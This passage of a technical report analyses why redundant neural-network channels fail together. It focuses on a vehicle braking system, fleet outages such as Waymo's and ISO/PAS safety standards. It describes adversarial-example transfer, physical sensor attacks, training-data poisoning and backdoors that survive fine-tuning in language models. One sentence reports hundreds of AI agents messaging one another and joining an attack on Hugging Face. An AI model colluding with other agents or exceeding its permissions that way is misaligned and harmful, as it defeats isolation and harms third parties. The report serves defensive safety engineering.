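An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. It transfers if it also fools other networks with different architectures and training data. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first examining this transfer in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the alteration lines up closely with a network's weights, but later work found that this doesn't explain transfer between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

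Because of transfer, an attacker doesn't need a copy of the car's network. They can design the input on a similar network and hope it works on the car's. If two redundant channels are similar enough, an input designed for one may also defeat the other.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured which similarities between detectors make an attack on one more likely to fool another. They trained 60 networks to recognise forged images of faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of forgeries. They then altered 2,000 forged images to fool each detector and checked whether the other 59 also accepted them as genuine.

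The table shows how much more often an attack transferred when two detectors shared one characteristic, with the other recorded characteristics held fixed. AutoAttack is a standard set of attack methods. CW–EOT searches for alterations that still work after small rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

| What the detectors shared | Increase with AutoAttack (percentage points) | Increase with CW–EOT (percentage points) |
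|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of architectures | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Every shared characteristic helped the attacker, but which one helped most depended on the attack. Architecture was the largest coupling factor for AutoAttack and pretraining was the largest for CW–EOT, so using two channels with different architectures but the same pretraining would have removed only the first. The effect of pretraining is a particular concern for the braking system's camera network and monitor, because it suggests that fine-tuning leaves some of the base model's weaknesses in place.

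This is better evidence about causes than most studies of accidental errors provide, because the researchers chose what each pair of detectors shared. But they trained each combination only once, and face images are much simpler than street scenes.

### Why low average transfer is weak protection

An altered image fooled another detector 7.21% of the time on average with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW–EOT. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 52%.

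Mamede and colleagues also calculated an upper limit by picking, for each image, the substitute detector and attack that worked best against the target. This raised the average success rate to 96.37%. When they excluded substitutes that shared the target's exact architecture or all of its forged training images, the rate was still 64.48%.

A real attacker who couldn't see which attempts worked on the target would do worse. The stricter rule still allowed substitutes with the same kind of pretraining, so a target with truly separate pretraining might resist better than 64.48% suggests. Many detectors were also poor at recognising kinds of forgery they hadn't trained on, which may have made them easier to fool.

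*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici (2021), who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen network. This uncertainty would deter an attacker who has one chance and faces serious consequences for failing, but it would matter less to someone who leaves an altered object beside a busy road, where thousands of cars pass it.

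### Whether defences and diverse ensembles resist attack

Adversarial training, a common defence, adds adversarial examples to a network's training data. This makes each network harder to fool, but using it in both channels creates a new coupling factor. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested four adversarially trained networks with different architectures, using attacks that changed each colour value in an image by at most 1.6% of its range. Direct attacks on one network succeeded 42.0% of the time, and attacks designed on another fooled it 13.6% of the time. Transferred attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average across all pairs, so the networks resisted most of them.

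Purifiers, which try to clean an image before a network processes it, did much worse. An attack designed against one purifier got past others 80.4% of the time on average, even though the purifiers used techniques as different as blurring, compression and image generation. The purifiers all fed the same network, which might explain some of this transfer. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared network can't explain most of it, because attacks designed on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones.

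Some evidence supports giving channels different defences. When Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, no attack transferred more than 6.4% of the time in either direction. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks crafted on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those crafted on ordinary networks, even when the target has a different architecture. Publishing an adversarially trained network could therefore make other networks less safe.

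None of these experiments attacked a complete ensemble, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a diverse one would resist attack. AutoAttack alterations designed for one detector fooled another about 12% of the time when both had the same kind of pretraining, but only 2% to 3% of the time when they had different kinds, which favours a diverse ensemble. But low transfer from a single network doesn't show that an ensemble is safe, because attackers can design one alteration against several networks at once. Wang and colleagues deliberately left this established technique out of their tests. They warn that even switching randomly between defences may fail if the defences have the same weaknesses.

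Whether adding a different channel helps also depends on the attacker's goal. In the emergency braking system, it makes it harder to hide a person from the car, but gives an attacker another way to make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Physical attacks on several sensors

A physical object can affect both a camera and a lidar, while altering a camera image affects only the camera. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that in 2021 Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects that fooled camera and lidar perception together and escaped every fusion-based detector the team tested. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues interfered with the lidar alone and defeated eight widely used perception algorithms, including some that combined lidar with a camera.

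The coupling factor in the first attack is the object that both sensors observe, which would be classed as a shared information input under Annex C. In the second attack, it is the fusion software, which accepted false lidar measurements even though the camera was working.

Attacks on several sensors at once have received little study. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 papers on attacks against vehicle perception and found that most targeted one sensor. Most also relied on simulation or recorded data, so they are weak evidence of how well an attack would work in rain or at speed. Several papers recommended sensor fusion as a defence against the attack they had demonstrated, often without testing it. Khan and colleagues then simulated coordinated interference with two sensors and produced convincing phantom objects.

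A radar would sense objects by a different physical principle, but Khan and colleagues cite work in which one kind of object disturbed camera, lidar and radar simultaneously. The simple program that brakes for any large cluster of lidar measurements might help more against objects designed to escape detection, because it doesn't need to recognise them. It would not protect against false lidar measurements, because it would brake for an object that isn't there. Checking whether the sensors agree could expose an attack on one of them, but not a coordinated attack that keeps their outputs consistent.

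### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison training data to give a network a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The network behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary testing seldom reveals the backdoor. Two networks with the same backdoor could complete 30 million test encounters without a joint failure and then fail together whenever the trigger appears.

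*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

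One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage during fine-tuning. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so adding clean data is a poor defence, at least for behaviours like these.

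The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complicated one might need more examples. All the models were language models, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to a network that finds pedestrians. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers normally give a model before release.

The coupling factor is the poisoned source, which can affect more components than the parts list shows. Two companies that compile separate training sets from the public web may both collect the same poisoned documents. In the braking system, tampered labels in the recorded drives could affect both the camera and lidar networks. But the two networks would fail together only if both sensors detected the trigger. A printed pattern, for example, might activate a backdoor in the camera network while the lidar network works normally.

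Training one channel on data that excludes the poisoned source prevents the poison from causing a shared failure, but only if engineers know where the data came from. Filtering is less dependable. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend also examining the trained model's internals and auditing it after training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

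### Backdoors inherited from a base model

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that fine-tuning a base model on trustworthy data may erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or change how it manifests. The paper also notes that Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that a backdoor in a pretrained model could survive fine-tuning.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a base model still worked about 40% of the time after researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The fine-tuned model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base model, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

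Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors from poisoned pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that they can, in models with up to 4 billion weights.

A backdoor in the braking system's base model could make the camera network miss a person and stop the monitor from raising an alarm. But fine-tuning might remove the backdoor from only one of the two networks.

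Building the monitor on a different base model prevents it from sharing a backdoor that someone inserted directly into the first model's weights. This may not work for a backdoor from poisoned public data, because both base models may have learned from the same data. Engineers therefore need to check the origins of both base models, which they can't do if a supplier keeps its training data secret.

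### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

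Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer of traits generally required the teacher and student to have the same base model. They explain that when both models start with the same weights, and certain other conditions hold, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can bring other traits with it. If the student starts with unrelated weights, the same training needn't make it resemble the teacher in other ways.

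Subliminal learning matters when engineers train one component on another's outputs. If the lidar network learns from the camera network's mistaken labels, an inspector can at least find the mistakes in the labels. Inspecting the data would not reveal a flaw passed on through subliminal learning, because every example could be correct.

Later experiments support the view that the base model matters. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a teacher model could pass on its skill at counting letters in words through answers to unrelated questions. A student with the teacher's base model improved by 16.8 percentage points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences did not transfer between two model families in either direction.

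Other results show that using a different base model doesn't completely prevent a trait from spreading. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on the same million number sequences. The student with the teacher's base model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student from another model family did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

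*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what the models shared more systematically. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had learned from their data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. But the largest increase in the second case was 61.1 points, so a small typical effect doesn't rule out a large one for a particular pair.

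Tang and colleagues also tested training in which the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students with the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage in acquiring them. Using a different base model is therefore a much less reliable countermeasure when engineers train a component on another model's probabilities instead of its final answers.

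Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. Tang and colleagues found the effect after adjusting every weight, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

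Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences in language models. They don't show that a tendency to miss pedestrians can pass between perception networks this way. Until someone tests that, the cautious choice is not to train a monitor on outputs from the network it checks, especially when the two share a base model.

### Where vehicle safety and cybersecurity standards meet

Attacks on vehicles fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. Engineers who follow it identify what an attacker could damage, rate how serious the harm would be, trace the possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, opportunity and knowledge of the product that an attacker would need.

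A feasibility rating suits attacks on shared models better than a failure rate does, because it measures the effort an attacker needs rather than how often an input occurs. A public base model should raise the rating, since anyone can download it and design attacks on it. The results of Mamede and colleagues suggest that keeping the finished network secret should lower the rating only a little.

ISO 26262 requires companies to have their functional safety and cybersecurity teams communicate, but neither it nor the automotive cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, gives a specific method for analysing models that share training data or a base model. Both teams can therefore miss the same problem. Safety engineers might accept two channels because their accidental failures seldom coincide, while security engineers examine each supplier's network separately without checking whether one attack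 would defeat both channels.

A provenance graph could connect the safety and security analyses. Safety engineers already need it to find common root causes, and security engineers could treat each root as something an attacker might poison or copy. For the braking system, security engineers would rate an attack on the recorded drives or the base model by the harm from losing all the components that depend on the attacked data or model, even if losing any one of them would be harmless.

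## When every vehicle or agent runs the same model

A flaw that defeats every channel in one car can do the same in every other car that runs the same software. ISO 26262 doesn't address this, because it covers only the systems within a single vehicle. Engineers who follow it consider whether two networks in one car could miss the same child, but not whether hundreds of cars could block a city's streets on the same evening.

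Cars that run the same neural network tend to respond alike to the same situation. Their responses can differ because each car senses the scene from its own position, but the differences may be too small to change the outcome.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

Suppose a situation affects 1,000 cars at once, and each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mishandling it. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, however strongly the failures depend on one another, but the dependence changes how they cluster. If the failures are fully shared, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every car fails because the common software can't handle the situation. The table also shows a mixed fleet, in which a tenth of each car's failures come from a cause that affects all the cars.

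| | Independent failures | One tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If only a tenth of the failures are shared, ten or more cars are about 1,000 times as likely to fail at once. The last column shows that a fleet with fully shared failures gets through 999 of every 1,000 such situations without a single failure, so its operator may see a good record and no warning before every car fails at once.

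The harm from injuries in separate crashes depends mainly on the average number of failures. If each failure injures one person, the expected number of injuries is one in all three fleets. The harm from blocked roads depends much more on timing, because a city can easily remove ten stalled cars over a year but may not be able to remove hundreds in an hour. Emergency services may also be unable to respond to that many failures at once.

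Dependence also matters to insurers. If each failure costs $100,000, the expected cost is $100,000 in every column. With independent failures, a reserve of $1 million would almost never run out. With fully shared failures, the insurer would owe $100 million in one situation out of 1,000. Li and colleagues extend this concern to separate organisations. If several hospitals built models for setting drug doses from similar public data, they could all prescribe wrong doses at the same time.

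A shared flaw causes many cars to fail at the same time only if many of them encounter the condition that triggers it. A truck being towed in an unusual way affects the few cars that pass it, whereas a power cut can affect hundreds.

### Two cars and one towed pickup

On December 11, 2023, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards through Phoenix at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo struck the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and the damage was minor. *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (Waymo, 2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The recall covered 444 vehicles (Shepardson, 2024, *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*).

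This was a common cause failure, because the second car ran the same software and would have met the same truck even if the first car had stayed in its depot. Such trucks are rare, so the flaw barely affected the fleet's average safety, but a second car that met this truck was very likely to make the same mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog.

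In a timeline for California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals had failed by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume, so answers took longer and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the Commission's metric classes as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

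To see how such a backlog can form, suppose 20 employees each take a minute to answer a request, and 800 cars each make one every two hours. The employees receive about seven requests a minute and can answer 20. If dark traffic signals make each car send a request after every half hour of driving, the cars would send about 27 a minute, more than the employees can answer. The queue grows until about 200 cars are standing still, each waiting roughly ten minutes.

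The cars therefore failed together in two ways. The power cut was a common cause, because it triggered the same cautious rule in every car and all the cars relied on the same remote staff. The delays also cascaded, since each waiting car lengthened the queue for the others. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis physically blocked others. Removing half the fleet beforehand would have helped the remaining cars, which distinguishes this case from the towed pickup.

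Stopping to ask for help is reasonable for one car, and a conventional safety analysis might well treat it as safe, but it became harmful when many cars did it at once during the power cut. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

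Remote staff may also be less independent of the cars than they seem. Smith points out that if the power cut had disabled all wireless communication, the cars would have lost remote help when they needed it most.

### Floods, closed lanes and stopped cars in 2026

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). So many cars stopping together strongly suggests a common cause, but the police cited only a suspected "system failure". That could have been a flaw in the software of every car or the failure of a central server that they all used. If the server failed, giving the cars different driving models would not have helped.

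A common cause can also be found before many cars fail. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, covers 3,791 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. The recall included vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so running two generations did not protect the fleet against this flaw.

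Waymo's cars repeatedly had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction zone on a California freeway. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from freeways.

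The simplest explanation for what the three cars did is a common cause, because they ran the same kind of software and met the same closure. Their behavior would be partly a cascade if one car took another's path as a sign that the lane was open. Engineers could check for this by replaying each car's recording with the other two cars removed.

Some joint failures have little to do with a shared driving model. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, and blocked traffic. If the cars had been stuck in the same gridlock, it was a common cause that could have drained any electric car. The stalled cars then made the congestion worse, which was a cascade.

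### Agents that can exchange messages

Failures among software agents are harder to classify, because the agents can both share a model and influence one another. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research described in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). The messages point to a cascade, but agents with the same weights might have been inclined to act alike without them. The number that joined isn't enough to determine how much the messages and the shared weights each contributed.

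### Staged updates and mixed versions

An update can become a common cause of failure because it can put a new flaw into every car at once. Operators can limit the damage by staging the update, which means installing it in a few cars first and watching them before continuing. If 30 cars in a fleet of 3,000 receive a bad update, the other 2,970 still have the old software.

Staging works best against flaws that appear often. If a car meets the triggering condition once in 100,000 days of driving, the 30 cars would meet it about once every nine years on average, and the full fleet about once a month. A trial of a few weeks would probably miss the flaw, and would also be unlikely to include a city-wide power cut.

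The main objection is that the old software may be less safe, particularly if the update corrects a known fault. Waymo installed its correction for towed vehicles across the fleet between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024. If it updated the 444 cars at a steady pace, they spent a total of about 5,100 days on the old software during that period. That was probably a small risk for such a rare situation, but it would be harder to accept for a fault that cars encountered every day.

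Operators can partly avoid this conflict by treating restrictions differently from new driving behaviour. After the flood incident, Waymo used maps and weather controls the same day to keep all the affected cars away from places and conditions where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. It was still working on the final remedy. A restriction can cause delays, but it is less likely than a retrained network to introduce an unexpected mistake.

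Keeping two versions in service permanently is another way to stop one flaw from affecting every car, but it makes it more likely that at least half the fleet will fail together. Suppose 500 cars run version A and 500 run version B, each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mishandling a situation, and the two versions' flaws are independent. The chance that all 1,000 cars fail is one in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 if they all ran the same version. But the chance that at least 500 fail doubles to about 2 in 1,000, because a flaw in either version is enough.

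Mixing the versions helps a great deal if the city can cope with 500 stopped cars but not 1,000. If even 50 are too many, mixing makes an unmanageable failure twice as likely. An older version that fails twice as often would raise the chance of a failure to about 3 in 1,000 and the expected number of stopped cars from 1 to 1.5. The calculation also favors the mixed fleet by assuming that the versions fail independently, which the flood recall gives reason to doubt.

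### Stopping the whole fleet

An operator that can't correct a shared flaw quickly can stop the cars instead, but a late order may reach cars that are already stuck. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at about 5:55 p.m. on the day of the power cut, yet the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark blackout areas so that cars there need less confirmation.

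A stop order also makes every car do the same thing, so a poorly planned one could cause the traffic jam it is meant to prevent. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. This approach requires working communications and enough places to park. Because communications can fail, cars need a way to leave the traffic lane without a remote instruction.

Restricting some of a fleet's trips can cause less disruption than stopping the whole fleet. After California's freeway ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept its cars on ordinary streets. During heavy rain on November 18, it suspended its whole Bay Area service, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports. Two of its cars had blocked traffic on flooded streets there that day. Even a fleet with weather restrictions may therefore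 need a rule for stopping entirely.

### Limits on simultaneous failures

ISO 26262 sets no limit on how many cars may fail at once. California's metric for stoppages counts each stop of at least two minutes, so a total of 100 could mean 100 minor incidents over several months or 100 blocked junctions in one evening. The metric sets no maximum for either.

San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows. It also wants operators to give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages, and to test their plans in joint exercises. These duties would make a simultaneous failure of many cars easier to manage, but the proposal doesn't specify how many stopped cars would be too many. A numerical limit might require the probability of more than 50 cars blocking traffic in one district at the same time to be below some very small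 value.

Operators would find it hard to prove that they met such a limit. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are substantial evidence about how one car handles a dark signal, but the power cut was only one trial of how the fleet handles a blackout. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one blackout in 100 would cause an unacceptable jam, Waymo would need about 300 comparable blackouts with no such jam. Simulations and joint exercises could supply some of the missing evidence if they include the remote staff and the city's dispatchers as well as the cars.

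## What newer AI safety standards and other industries offer

Standards committees have published several documents about machine learning since Part 9 of ISO 26262 came out in 2018, and aircraft and nuclear engineers have their own ways of checking whether redundant systems are independent. The designers of the emergency braking system would want three things from any of these sources: a list of causes of dependent failure that includes shared training data and base models, a description of the evidence needed to establish independence, and a figure for how much safety a given amount of diversity adds.

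### Insufficiencies under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 applies when two fault-free networks both miss a half-hidden child. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the methods the standard recommends. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use to find unsafe commands and how they could arise. Another is cause tree analysis, an adaptation of the fault tree. Engineers combine these methods with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur.

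A cause tree can represent a shared insufficiency the way a fault tree represents a shared voltage drop. Suppose one in 100 people in the road is more than half hidden, and each network misses 90% of these hidden people. An analyst who counts this condition separately for each network gets a joint miss rate of (0.01 × 0.9)², or about 0.008%. Counting it once, as a condition that affects both networks, gives 0.01 × 0.9², or about 0.8%. The correct rate is a hundred times as high, even if the networks' misses are otherwise unrelated.

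The analyst still has to know that half-hidden people are a problem. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. However, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) points out that an annex to ISO 21448 covers the implications for machine learning.

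### How PAS 8800 divides the work

The car industry's most detailed guidance on machine learning is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. Despite the name, ISO sells the full text and makes only the contents pages and introduction public.

According to the introduction, engineers use clauses adapted from ISO 26262 for malfunctions and an extension of ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

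PAS 8800 also covers some networks that ISO 21448 doesn't, because ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on awareness of the car's situation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a network that estimates how much charge a battery has left, and uses only ISO 26262 and PAS 8800. If a car had two such networks, both trained on data from batteries in a warm laboratory, they might both overestimate the charge on a cold morning, an insufficiency that PAS 8800 would cover.

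At least one standard therefore covers an insufficiency that two channels share, but engineers may still not check for it because of the order in which they apply the standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already split the vehicle's safety target into a target for each AI component.

Suppose engineers assume that a system's camera and lidar channels fail independently, so they split a target of one missed person in a million into one in 1,000 for each channel. The team working on each channel then follows PAS 8800 and meets its target, but the system could still miss one person in 1,000 if both channels miss the same people. The engineers made the mistaken assumption before either team started work, and neither team had a reason to test it.

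PAS 8800 has a reporting requirement that could catch this mistake. Developers must report an AI system's known insufficiencies, and the inputs they affect, to the engineers responsible for the larger system (Hawkins, 2025, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). If both teams report that their networks miss half-hidden people, those engineers can compare the reports and see the overlap. They won't see it if neither team has found the problem. They might also overlook it if one team writes "people behind cars" and the other writes "small objects near vehicles".

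The public pages of PAS 8800 give little attention to Part 9 of ISO 26262. In an August 2024 draft, ISO (2024) named Parts 4, 6 and 8 as the parts that PAS 8800 was adapting. The published introduction refers to the whole series, so it doesn't exclude Part 9, but the contents pages list no section on dependent failures.

### Architecture, data and safety analysis in PAS 8800

Clause 10 of PAS 8800 covers architecture. According to Hawkins, its requirements include choosing measures to reduce the risk from AI components' errors and arguing that those measures are effective. A team that relies on a second network would therefore have to argue that it reduces this risk. An assessor could then ask about shared training data, but the requirement doesn't specify how good the evidence has to be.

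The draft's contents pages list an annex with several pages on architectural redundancy. The annex also lists transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned on one task for another, as a training safety measure. This is reasonable for a single network, because a good base model may have learned from far more images than a car maker could collect, but two channels that use the same base model have a common source of mistakes. The heading alone doesn't show whether ISO warns about this.

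Hawkins applies PAS 8800 to a network that recognises traffic signs. The vehicle has several parallel channels, but the example covers only the network for camera images. One requirement is that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one within 80 metres.

A network could meet this requirement and still miss 5% of the frames of every sign, which would do little harm because the car sees each sign in many frames. It could also meet the requirement and miss every frame of one sign in 20, and so could a second channel that missed the same signs. The engineers would need a second requirement that limits how often both channels miss the same sign.

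Clause 11 is the most relevant to shared data. According to slides by exida (2025), the clause requires developers to identify insufficiencies in their data, set requirements for data sets, analyse the data sets for safety and verify them. The slides also say that how to meet these requirements can be unclear. They advise developers to identify the factors that affect a model's behaviour and check that the training and test sets cover the full range of each.

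Engineers could extend this advice to redundant networks by checking both training sets against one list of factors. If the list included how much of a person is hidden, they would find that neither set had labels for people who are more than half hidden. This check works even if the teams collected their data separately, so it can reveal shared gaps that a provenance record would miss. However, it can't reveal gaps in factors that aren't on the list.

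According to ISO, the safety analysis in PAS 8800 focuses on insufficiencies. Clause 13 covers this analysis and has a section on using test results, where joint tests of two channels would fit. The public pages don't show whether ISO requires such tests.

PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in development tools, but it gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods, such as an AI system that labels training data.

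### TS 5083 and UL 4600

For automated vehicles, ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the vehicle-level work that PAS 8800 starts from. Simkin (2021) described the planned document as guidance on the steps for developing and validating a vehicle with a safe automated driving system. According to ISO, Annex B of TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to such systems. These public descriptions don't mention a rule that engineers must justify any independence they assume when splitting a safety target, though one would fit well in TS 5083.

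UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* reports that the standard identifies problems specific to neural networks, such as adversarial examples, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. An assessor could therefore reject a claim of independence based only on the networks having different suppliers. The paper's summary of UL 4600 mentions neither shared training data nor a numerical credit for diversity.

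### TR 5469 on redundancy and diversity

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety systems across all industries. It is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by its use. Level A is for AI that operates inside a safety-related system, and level B is for AI that engineers use only during development. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that can't affect it. PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on AI systems that label training data, but TR 5469 would at least classify them as level B.

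India adopted the report unchanged, and Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) contains its advice on redundancy. The report recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists several ways to do so:

- different teams
- separate labelling rules
- different formulations of the problem
- different training data
- diverse hardware
- diverse sensors
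- different methods of self-checking
- different AI technology

This list is much more useful for the braking system than Annex C of Part 9, because it includes both training data and labelling rules. If the lidar team had used its own rules and told annotators to label half-hidden people, its network might have detected the child. The list doesn't include base models, and "different AI technology" may not cover them, because two networks with very different architectures could still learn from the same larger model's outputs.

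The report also suggests a form of N-version programming, which it describes as using independently trained models that are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. The experiments on separately developed programs give good reason to doubt that the models' errors will rarely overlap, so engineers should test whether they do.

The report's advice on monitors has a similar problem. It tells engineers to consider how independent a monitor that uses AI is from the system it checks. But one of the report's examples is a monitor that learns partly from that system's outputs, so it could learn to treat the system's mistakes as normal. The example also uses labelled data, which would help only where the labels are correct.

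The report allows an analytical argument as evidence that redundant networks are independent. This argument draws on verification and validation, with simulations to demonstrate that the networks have no common cause failures. Simulations can reveal such failures but can't rule them out, because the simulator may not include the people that both networks fail to detect.

The report is more realistic about the errors of a single AI system, explaining that testing gives no hard upper limit on the error rate, only a statistical confidence interval that depends on the test data resembling actual use. An assessor could reasonably apply the same reasoning to joint failures. The report also notes that many diversity metrics exist, but it doesn't convert any of them into safety credit.

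### The successor to TR 5469

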